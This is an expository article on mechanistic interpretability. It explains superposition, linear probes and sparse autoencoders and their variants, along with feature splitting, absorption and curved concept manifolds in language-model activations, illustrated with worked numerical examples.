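# Identifying interpretable features in neural networks without presupposing them

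## What counts as a feature, and what it means not to presuppose one

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies what the network should represent between input and output. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out what it does represent after training, by examining its internal states and the computations that connect them. Much of their work is a search for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a curve".

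A researcher can start with a concept and test whether the network represents it, or she can decompose the network's internal states first and then work out what the parts correspond to. The second approach is useful because networks do not always solve problems the way people would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed base by using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so they would probably not have thought to test for it.

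### Layers, activations and neurons

A neural network computes in a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is the *activation* at that layer. An activation can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate activation vector for each token. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read from.

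A *neuron*, loosely, is one entry of such a vector, but the individual axes matter only in some parts of a network. They matter inside a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, because a function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) acts on each entry by itself. The residual stream has no such function, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with entirely different entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer has a "privileged basis" when its axes matter, and they mostly keep the word "neuron" for those axes.

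Early work on image models interpreted neurons one at a time, with some success. The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves, but it also has one that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs *polysemantic*, and they seem to be the norm in language models.

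### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The simplest explanation for why neurons and features don't match one to one is that the features are cleanly separated but don't line up with individual neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two features that lie along two perpendicular neurons. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, mention another possibility, that noise during training, for instance from switching neurons off at random, may lead a network to spread one feature over several neurons.

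The training objective can also favour mixed neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common properties, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Sparse activations therefore don't guarantee unmixed neurons. The same researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still mixed.

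The explanation that has shaped the field most is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*. If a network uses those extra directions, its features interfere with each other. When one feature is present, a reading along an overlapping direction picks up a little of it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, those with overlapping directions seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

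Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which fits in one dimension. Let two features *f*₁ and *f*₂ each be 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently, and let the layer store *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Reading *f*₁ back as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*) is right on every input except those where both features are present, because then *h* = 0 and both look absent. This recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is about 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half, however rare the features are, because half of the variance in *h* comes from the other feature.

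With three non-negative features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, ReLU also removes all the interference as long as only one feature is present at a time. When all three are present equally, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features present.

Toy networks learn such arrangements through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 synthetic features of varying importance into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of features and the network learns *W* and *b*. When the features were always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network kept more than five, at first by placing features in opposed pairs, as in *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂.

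*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, since they have other possible causes, and the extraction methods it inspired can return interpretable results even where there is no superposition. Capacity, at least, does not rule it out. The theoretical paper *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even when a linear map must be able to recover them. The ceiling of one half applies only to the one-dimensional case.

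### Features as directions

All of this takes for granted that a feature is a direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* makes the assumption explicit. It holds that the activation on an input *x* is approximately a weighted sum,

*h*(*x*) ≈ ρ₁(*x*)*w*₁ + ρ₂(*x*)*w*₂ + …,

where ρ₁(*x*) is the degree to which *x* has the first property and *w*₁ is a fixed direction for that property, and so on. Features then combine by addition, and a stronger presence of a property shows as a longer step along its direction. The properties themselves can be as complicated as one likes; only the step from properties to activations has to be linear.

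The familiar example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This example is easy to overinterpret. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one well-known set of embeddings reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

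The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent *all* their features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, and there are concrete exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange around a circle. The weak form, that *some* features are directions, has a great deal of support, but Lee and colleagues point out that hardly anything could refute it. They would prefer that researchers specify the model, layer, feature definition and test data for each claim, and judge the claim on those terms. That seems right, and it applies equally to features that nobody defined beforehand.

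### Two ways to ask about legal text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the difference between legal text and other text. In the concept-first approach, the researcher collects passages, labels each one as legal or not, runs the model on them, and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then fits a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. A linear probe estimates the probability that a passage is legal as σ(*w*·*h*(*x*) + *b*), where *h*(*x*) is the activation for passage *x*, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and fitting sets *w* and *b*. If the probe does well on passages it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about whether a passage is legal, and *w* is a candidate for the direction that represents it.

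The extraction-first approach uses no labels. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, records the activations, and fits a *dictionary*, a set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that uses only a few dictionary entries at a time for the reconstruction. Each entry, with its direction and its activation on every input, is a *latent*. The researcher interprets a latent only after this step, by looking for what the passages that activate it most have in common. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 latents. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Towards monosemanticity*, lists ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text, nutrition statements and legal language, although nobody had labeled any passage as legal.

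Probing can only find concepts for which somebody thought to build a labelled dataset. It can also give misleading results when the labelled concept is close to the one the model uses but not the same. Researchers trained a model on move records of the board game Othello and probed it for which squares held black stones and which held white. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy. When they probed instead for "my stone" and "your stone", relative to the player to move, accuracy in a middle layer rose to 99%. The model did represent the board, but by player rather than by colour. A middling score for "legal text" could likewise mean that the model sorts documents by a related distinction, such as binding versus non-binding language. It could also mean that the information is present in a form that no linear probe can read, as with the two features in one dimension.

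High scores can also mislead. If the legal passages happen to have longer sentences than the rest, the probe may be measuring only sentence length. Even a sound probe shows only that information is available, and the model may never use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the example of BERT, an older language model. Linear probes read parts of speech from its activations with more than 97% accuracy, but when Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes use, BERT's performance at predicting words barely changed. Probes of similar capacity can also score well on random labels, which suggests that some of the accuracy comes from memorisation by the probe.

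Extraction requires neither a labelled dataset nor a guess at the right concept, but it has no built-in sign of failure. A probe for an absent concept will usually score badly on new passages, whereas a dictionary-fitting procedure returns a full set of latents whatever vectors it receives. Some of these latents may be artefacts of the fitting that help to rebuild activations efficiently but correspond to nothing the network computes with. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder supplies a basis that rebuilds its training data well, but this does not show that it is the only such basis. A latent that is active on statutes and contracts is still an encouraging find, but so far it is only a correlation, like a good probe score.

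Extraction can miss things too. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a researcher looking for a particular concept in a dictionary usually finds no small set of latents for it. If no latent for legal text turns up, she can't tell from that alone whether the model divides up the subject differently, the dictionary is too small, or the text used to train it contained too little law.

### What extraction still assumes

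A method that doesn't start from a predefined concept still relies on assumptions, such as which layer to study. Probes for sentiment do best in the middle layers of several models and worse towards the end. There is also evidence that some representations span several layers. If so, a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of them.

The choice of text matters at least as much. Researchers generally found no good latents for refusing harmful requests when they fitted sparse autoencoders to activations from general pretraining text, but they did find them when they used activations from chat-formatted text. The network was presumably doing the same thing in both cases. This is awkward for a method meant to reveal a network's own units, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge.

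A standard dictionary also presupposes the form that features take. It consists of single directions that add up, so it assumes linearity and can at best recover a circular arrangement of weekdays in pieces. It also assumes sparsity, on the theory that decompositions with few active parts are the ones people can interpret. This theory has some merit, but only up to a point. A large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent, which would be maximally sparse but explain nothing.

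Finally, the researcher sets the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues decomposed their one layer into between 512 and 131,072 latents, and did most of their detailed analysis on a run with 4,096. A small dictionary might have one latent for legal language where a larger one has separate latents for contracts, statutes and court opinions. So the number of features found depends partly on the size the researcher chooses. Whether any one size is correct depends on whether networks have a single true decomposition, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see no reason to assume.

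### The signal, its content and the word "feature"

"The model has a legal-text feature" can mean either that there is a certain direction in activation space or that the model represents a certain property of documents. Williams and colleagues trace much confusion to this ambiguity and borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind to resolve it. The *vehicle* is the internal signal that represents something, such as a neuron or a direction. The *content* is the outside condition that the signal represents.

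Extraction finds vehicles, such as latents or directions, but does not establish their content, meaning what they represent. Content is often hard to determine. A latent that is active on contracts might stand for legal text, for formal prose in general, or for the presence of words like "hereinafter", and these are hard to tell apart because they occur together in ordinary documents. The distinction between vehicle and content also matters when comparing models. Two separately trained networks have different activation spaces, so a direction in one cannot simply be equated with a direction in the other, and a claim that both have "the same feature" must be at least partly about content.

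Even among people who use "feature" for the vehicle, usage varies. Joshi and colleagues distinguish four senses, which come apart in the legal-text case:

| "Feature" as | What it would be here | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One neuron that is active on legal passages | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Direction | The vector *w* of a successful probe | Many directions can predict the label about equally well |
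| Dictionary entry | One latent of a sparse autoencoder | Another dictionary may have no such entry |
| Circuit node | A unit inside a subnetwork that drives how the model continues a contract | Its role may be specific to the task under study |

The dictionary-entry sense is now the most common. Definitions also differ in strictness. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a concept for it. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace a feature and treat its meaning as a separate question. A latent that is active on every legal passage but whose removal doesn't change the model's output is a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition, but not under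 Barez and colleagues', because it fails the causal requirement.

Many researchers call a dictionary entry a "latent" to avoid assuming anything about what it represents. They can then reserve "feature" for a property that the network represents. A latent is at most a candidate feature until there is evidence of what it represents and what the network does with it.

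## Extracting candidate directions with sparse dictionaries

Training a sparse autoencoder requires a network with fixed weights, a place in it to read activations from, and a large amount of text. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. They ran the model on 400,000 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and collected roughly 410 million activations from the residual stream about halfway through the network. They then trained a dictionary of 46,080 latents on these activations, 60 for each dimension of the residual stream.

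A latent *fires* on a token when its value there is above zero. Many of the latents turned out to be dead, which Braun and colleagues define as firing on none of 500,000 tokens. In one ordinary run, about 26,000 latents stayed alive, and an average of 69 fired on each token. Researchers call this average L0.

After discarding the dead latents, the researcher runs text through the model again and records the value of every latent at every token. She then collects the passages on which each latent fires most strongly. For one latent, these might be clauses from leases and licence agreements.

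### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes a list of latent values *z* from the network's activation *h*, and the decoder computes a reconstruction *ĥ* from *z*:

*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each latent has one row in *U* and one column in *D*. The row, together with an offset in *b*, determines which activations make the latent fire. The column is the latent's direction, which the decoder multiplies by the latent's value and adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts *U*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise the average, over all the collected activations, of

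‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives sparser latents and a worse reconstruction.

Penalising the number of active latents directly would provide no useful gradient for training, because that number stays the same when an active latent's value changes slightly. The L1 penalty does provide one, but it can be reduced without making the latents any sparser. Doubling a column of *D* and halving the corresponding latent's value leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves that latent's penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every column at one.

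Older dictionary methods, such as K-SVD, search for a good *z* separately for each activation. Barez and colleagues note that this is too slow for the volumes of data that language models produce. The encoder replaces the search with a single step, though the resulting *z* may be less sparse.

### One forward pass by hand

Suppose an activation is *h* = (2, 0.6) and a dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, the rows of *U* equal these directions, every entry of *b* is −0.4, and *c* is zero. Before ReLU, each latent's value is the dot product of its row with *h*, minus 0.4.

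| Latent | Value before ReLU | Value after ReLU | Contribution to *ĥ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 1.6 | (1.6, 0) |
| 2 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 | (0, 0.2) |
| 3 | −1.2 − 0.48 − 0.4 = −2.08 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (1.6, 0.2), which is off by 0.4 in each entry, so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, and the loss is 0.50.

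Training would raise both active values, since the reconstruction is too small, but not all the way to 2 and 0.6. For the first latent, the relevant part of the loss is (2 − *z*₁)² + 0.1*z*₁, which is lowest at *z*₁ = 1.95. For the second, the best value is 0.55. The L1 penalty therefore makes the values of active latents too low, even when their directions are exactly right. This effect, called *shrinkage*, is one reason researchers looked for other ways to enforce sparsity.

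### Simpler methods and their assumptions

Sparse autoencoders are one of many ways to decompose activations without labels. The older methods also need some assumption in place of named concepts, and the three directions above show how much the results depend on which assumption the researcher picks.

| Method | Assumption in place of named concepts | Result for three directions in a plane |
|---|---|---|
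| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Important directions carry the most variance and are perpendicular to each other | At most two directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Activations are mixtures of statistically independent sources, as many as there are dimensions | At most two directions |
| Non-negative factorisation (NMF) | Activations are sums of parts, with no negative numbers anywhere | No place for (−0.6, −0.8) |
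| Clustering | Each activation belongs to one group | Three groups are possible, but (2, 0.6) goes into only one |
| Sparse autoencoder | Each activation combines a few directions out of many | Room for all three |

PCA and standard ICA cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so they cannot list all the features of a layer in superposition. PCA also ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance may still have a large effect on the network's computation. ICA drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular. It has provable guarantees when the sources are independent, but it cannot separate Gaussian sources. Properties of text are also seldom independent (a passage in legal English, for example, is more likely than most to contain Latin).

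Clustering, for instance by *k*-means, replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed number of centres. This would suit a network that represented one thing at a time. A residual-stream activation probably represents the current word, its grammatical role, the language and the topic at once, and a single cluster label can't convey them all.

NMF allows combinations of directions but forbids negative entries, which activations often have. A relaxed version called Semi-NMF requires only the amount of each direction to be non-negative and lets the directions point anywhere. According to Barez and colleagues, Shafran and colleagues (2026) found it competitive with sparse autoencoders in small-scale evaluations. Liu and Han (2026) got comparable results from ICA, and they attribute its earlier poor results to implementations unsuited to activations. PCA has done worse than sparse autoencoders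 at detecting concepts and steering models, but better in some tests of where a network stores information. The case for sparse autoencoders over these alternatives is therefore less settled than their popularity suggests, although they run fast and make the assumption that best fits superposition.

### The first large dictionaries

In the 1990s Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to decompose natural images into parts, and found that the parts resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the activations of small language models. They used the ReLU encoder and L1 penalty described above, and many of the latents had recognisable themes.

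It was unclear whether this would work on a large model. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Shi and colleagues report that the largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive, and that each of the three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic artificially raised the latent's value, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every response.

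That intervention made the method famous. It showed that the direction could influence what the model wrote, which a list of passages cannot show. However, the reconstructions missed up to a third of the variance, and most features in the largest dictionary were dead.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training the collection took over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Its developers warn that many latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million distinct features.

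### Deciding how many latents may fire

The L1 penalty penalizes latent activity in general without fixing how many latents are active. That number depends on λ, and researchers can only discover how by training. Newer variants control the number more directly, and each relies on its own assumption about how many features an input contains.

*TopK* drops the penalty and keeps the *k* largest latent values for each activation, setting the rest to zero. In the example above, *k* = 1 would keep the first latent's 1.6 and discard the second's 0.2. Without a penalty on size, the remaining value is not shrunk, and training can bring it up to 2. Published values of *k* mostly lie between 32 and 150. The method assumes that every token needs the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated sentence.

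*BatchTopK* fixes the number of active latents only on average. It pools the latent values from a batch of activations and keeps the largest ones overall. Suppose the batch contains (2, 0.6) and a weaker activation, (0.55, 0.5), whose first two latents have values of 0.15 and 0.1. With an average of one latent per activation, TopK would keep 1.6 from the first activation and 0.15 from the second. BatchTopK would keep 1.6 and 0.2, both from the first, leaving the second with no active latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that the latents for one input do not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

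*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5, the example would again keep 1.6 and lose 0.2. The number of active latents can vary between inputs, and the loss penalises that number directly. Because the number has no usable gradient, training approximates one with a straight-through estimator. JumpReLU makes the weakest assumption about how many features are present, but it needs the most tuning.

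Dead latents are a separate problem. A latent that never fires receives little or no training signal, so it tends to stay dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically restarted dead latents on examples that the dictionary reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues trained them to reconstruct what the live latents had missed, and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With these measures, only 7% of latents died in their dictionary of 16 million, compared with up to 90% in large dictionaries without them.

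No variant is best at everything. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has given the most accurate reconstructions at a given L0, but that such gains do not reliably carry over to other tests. For example, the Gated SAE, an earlier variant, computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. At many sites it needed only about half as many active latents for the same fidelity, but human raters who did not know which method had produced each latent found its latents about as interpretable as those from the older method.

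The choice of variant may also affect which concepts are found. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that every type of sparse autoencoder can detect only some of the concepts in a model's activations, depending on its built-in assumptions. A latent that appears under several variants is thus a better candidate than one that depends on a particular sparsity rule.

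### Larger dictionaries: splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. This can be an improvement. For example, a latent for the word "bank" might split into one for financial institutions and one for riverbanks. Cunningham and colleagues interpreted the several apostrophe latents they found as finer units that the smaller dictionary had combined.

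Other splits look more like flaws. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where it matters which name came first. The sparse autoencoder spread this simple two-way distinction over at least ten latents, which fired on small and mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident theme. Splits of this kind can lower the loss even when the data contain only two underlying groups, so a split does not prove that the network represents the finer distinction.

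*Absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for legal text and another for patents. Since every patent is a legal text, both should fire on a patent. But the patent latent's direction can come to include the direction for legal text, and the legal-text latent then stops firing on patents. Anyone who used it to detect legal text would miss all the patents without knowing it, because its strongest examples would still look consistent.

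The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement. Suppose the general property and the specific one have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present with strength 1. Two latents, one for each property, would each have the value 1, for a total of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

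Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with S in Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's smaller open models. The latent agreed well with a supervised probe for the same property, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. It didn't fire on the word "short", but a latent specific to that word did. When the researchers set the word-specific latent to zero, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the wrong letters, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe for S. The word-specific latent evidently carried the first-letter information in place of the S latent.

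Across many dictionaries, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases and became more common as the dictionaries got larger and sparser. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and they cover only spelling. How often absorption affects more abstract concepts is unknown.

*Matryoshka* SAEs try to prevent absorption. They keep the BatchTopK rule, but the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, then a larger part that contains it, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The early latents cannot leave gaps for later, more specialised ones to fill, so they tend to stay general. On Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the absorption score for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same L0, but explained variance fell by two percentage points. However, the training imposes an assumed hierarchy from general to specific, so the result cannot show that the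 network has one.

### Sparsity level, training text and target

A dictionary that is too small merges features that tend to occur together, the reverse of the splitting problem. The same happens when L0 is too low. If legal text and Latin phrases often occur together and only a few latents are allowed to fire, a single latent for the mixture can reduce reconstruction error more than a pure latent for either. An L0 that is too high also produces mixtures, but of a different, degenerate kind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that many commonly used dictionaries have an L0 that is too low.

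Minimizing reconstruction error won't find the right level of sparsity, because the error generally falls as more latents are allowed to fire. Merged latents are also not always mistakes. Shi and colleagues point out that networks themselves sometimes merge correlated features, and a dictionary that reproduces such a merger describes the network correctly.

Training text also matters, though perhaps less than one would hope. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that Gemma Scope's dictionaries for chat models had missed features specific to conversation, because they had not been trained on any of the models' own replies. They trained new dictionaries on conversations and also fine-tuned existing ones. Both methods made the latents about equally better at detecting harmful requests, so they recommend fine-tuning, which takes less compute. Fine-tuning closed only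 about half the gap between the latents and an ordinary linear probe.

Braun and colleagues question the use of squared error as the training target, because it gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. In one of their ordinary dictionaries, 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction hardly changed the model's output, except at the first token of a passage.

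Their alternative, *end-to-end* training, feeds the reconstruction into the rest of the network and penalises changes in the predicted next token. At about the same loss of predictive accuracy, the number of active latents (L0) fell from 69 to 28. But the later layers could now compute a similar output in a different way, and their activations did diverge from the original ones. A version that also penalises this divergence needed 37 active latents, and it used only two latents for the high-variance direction. End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. The extra time seems reasonable for a researcher who wants to find the units a network computes with, although most public dictionaries still use the ordinary target.

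### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025 researchers had begun to ask whether latents could do anything that simpler tools couldn't. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each task they trained a probe on up to 128 latents, chosen because their average values differed most between the two classes. They then simulated trying several methods on each task and keeping the one that did best on validation data. Adding the latent-based probes to the options changed the choice in 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average score on fresh data.

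On average, latents did not help even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, which is where Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to help most. They also did not help when the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples, such as text in another language. Dictionary size made little difference, but a higher L0 improved the probes.

Smith and colleagues found much the same with harmful requests. They tested whether probes could still recognise these requests under new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals). Ordinary linear probes recognised them almost perfectly. No single latent could fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents fitted them and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks,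 which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) observe that in every failure the researcher supplied the concept, and the latents had only to detect it or act on it. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about an input than the activation it came from, so a probe on the activation starts with an advantage. Steering with latents is also at a disadvantage, because anyone who wants a model to talk about a subject can ask it to, and models get a lot of training in following instructions. In a comparison that Peng and colleagues discuss, prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than raising the value of the most relevant latent.

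Peng and colleagues argue that the proper use of sparse autoencoders is discovery, since neither a probe nor a prompt can suggest concepts that nobody has thought of. Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, selected latents that predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description served as a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more engagement". More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from rival methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

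In another example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line. The model seemed to have planned the rhyme, and interventions on its internal state confirmed this. The latent's specificity mattered because a latent for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

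Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Once researchers have used a latent to identify a possible concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. This test would correct for a latent that missed half the relevant headlines. But a monitor for harmful requests that relied on such a latent would miss half of those requests.

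Smith and colleagues reported negative results, but they had a small success using latents to find a fault in their dataset. Their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could exploit the difference. They think they could probably have found this without latents, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to look for faults in datasets, and they obtained comparable results with simple baselines.

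The distinction between known and unknown concepts may be less sharp than Peng and colleagues' title suggests, and they concede that latents may still prove useful for known concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering with sparse autoencoders can match LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, when researchers select and label the latents properly. If so, some of the earlier failures came from picking the wrong latents.

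Another objection is that people wanted more than discovery. In an exchange that Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, one of the experimenters recalled that the early hopes also included crisp representations of concepts and, ideally, a complete decomposition. Finding unknown concepts, the experimenter wrote, "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". Marks doubted that probing with a few latents tests crispness. The objection still stands, because a tool can be excellent at suggesting concepts and yet give a poor inventory of what a network represents.

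The headline study's hypotheses are about headlines and readers, and they would be just as true if the model that produced the numerical representations had no internal unit for protests. The claim about the couplet, however, is about the model itself, and Lindsey and colleagues could not have settled it from the latent alone, without the interventions.

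## Extracting candidates that are not single directions

Every latent in a sparse autoencoder has one fixed direction. If a network represents a concept along a curve, the autoencoder can still reconstruct the activations well by giving each stretch of the curve its own latents. Neither the reconstruction error nor a list of the passages on which each latent fires will show that these latents belong together. Sparse autoencoders also fall short if the natural parts of a network are pieces of its weights, because they describe only the activations that the weights produce. Researchers, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, have therefore begun to extract clusters of latents, blocks of several directions, and simple pieces of weight matrices.

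### Temperature and the days of the week

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, 150 prompts of the form "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", each with a different temperature. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and plotted their main components. The activations formed a continuous path with two ends, with similar temperatures close together. Prompts about days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

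Researchers call such a shape a *manifold*. Mathematicians define the term strictly, but here it means a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. Bhalla and colleagues admit that their use of the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

They also tested whether the model's output depends on these shapes. They averaged the activations for each range of temperatures, then moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next. As they did so, the model's probabilities for continuations such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" rose and fell smoothly. This is good evidence that the model's output depends on the temperature curve. But the researchers chose the concept and wrote the prompts, so the experiment doesn't help anyone find a curve for a concept they haven't already thought of.

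Reconstructing a curve can take more directions than the number of quantities the curve represents. A single angle, θ, gives the position on the weekday circle, but the circle's points (cos θ, sin θ) span a plane, so reconstructing it takes two directions.

### How latents divide up a curve

A sparse autoencoder can represent the weekday circle in three ways. In *shattering*, each day has its own latent, and no two of these latents fire together. In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of latents fires on every day, and their values together give the day's position on the circle. In *dilution*, several latents fire on each day and neighbouring days share some of them, but no small group covers the whole circle.

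Compact capture is the most useful of these for interpretation, and Bhalla and colleagues prove that it is possible under certain conditions. If the curve occupies *k* dimensions, the dictionary must contain *k* directions that exactly span them, its reconstruction must be accurate, and the cosine similarity between any two of its directions must be below 1/(2*k* − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. The proof assumes an idealised way of computing the latent values. Ordinary training does not push the directions to meet these conditions, since the loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity.

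In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, four of them present in each activation, compact capture worked best when about four latents could fire. With fewer, the shapes were split among unrelated latents, and with many more, redundant latents covered the same regions. Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama and found dilution in all of them. The reconstruction of each shape kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied.

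In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. Both labels seem accurate, but someone who read them separately would conclude that the model has separate features for cold weather and heat, and would miss the scale that connects them. When the input is a year, some latents fire on a particular last digit, while others track the decade.

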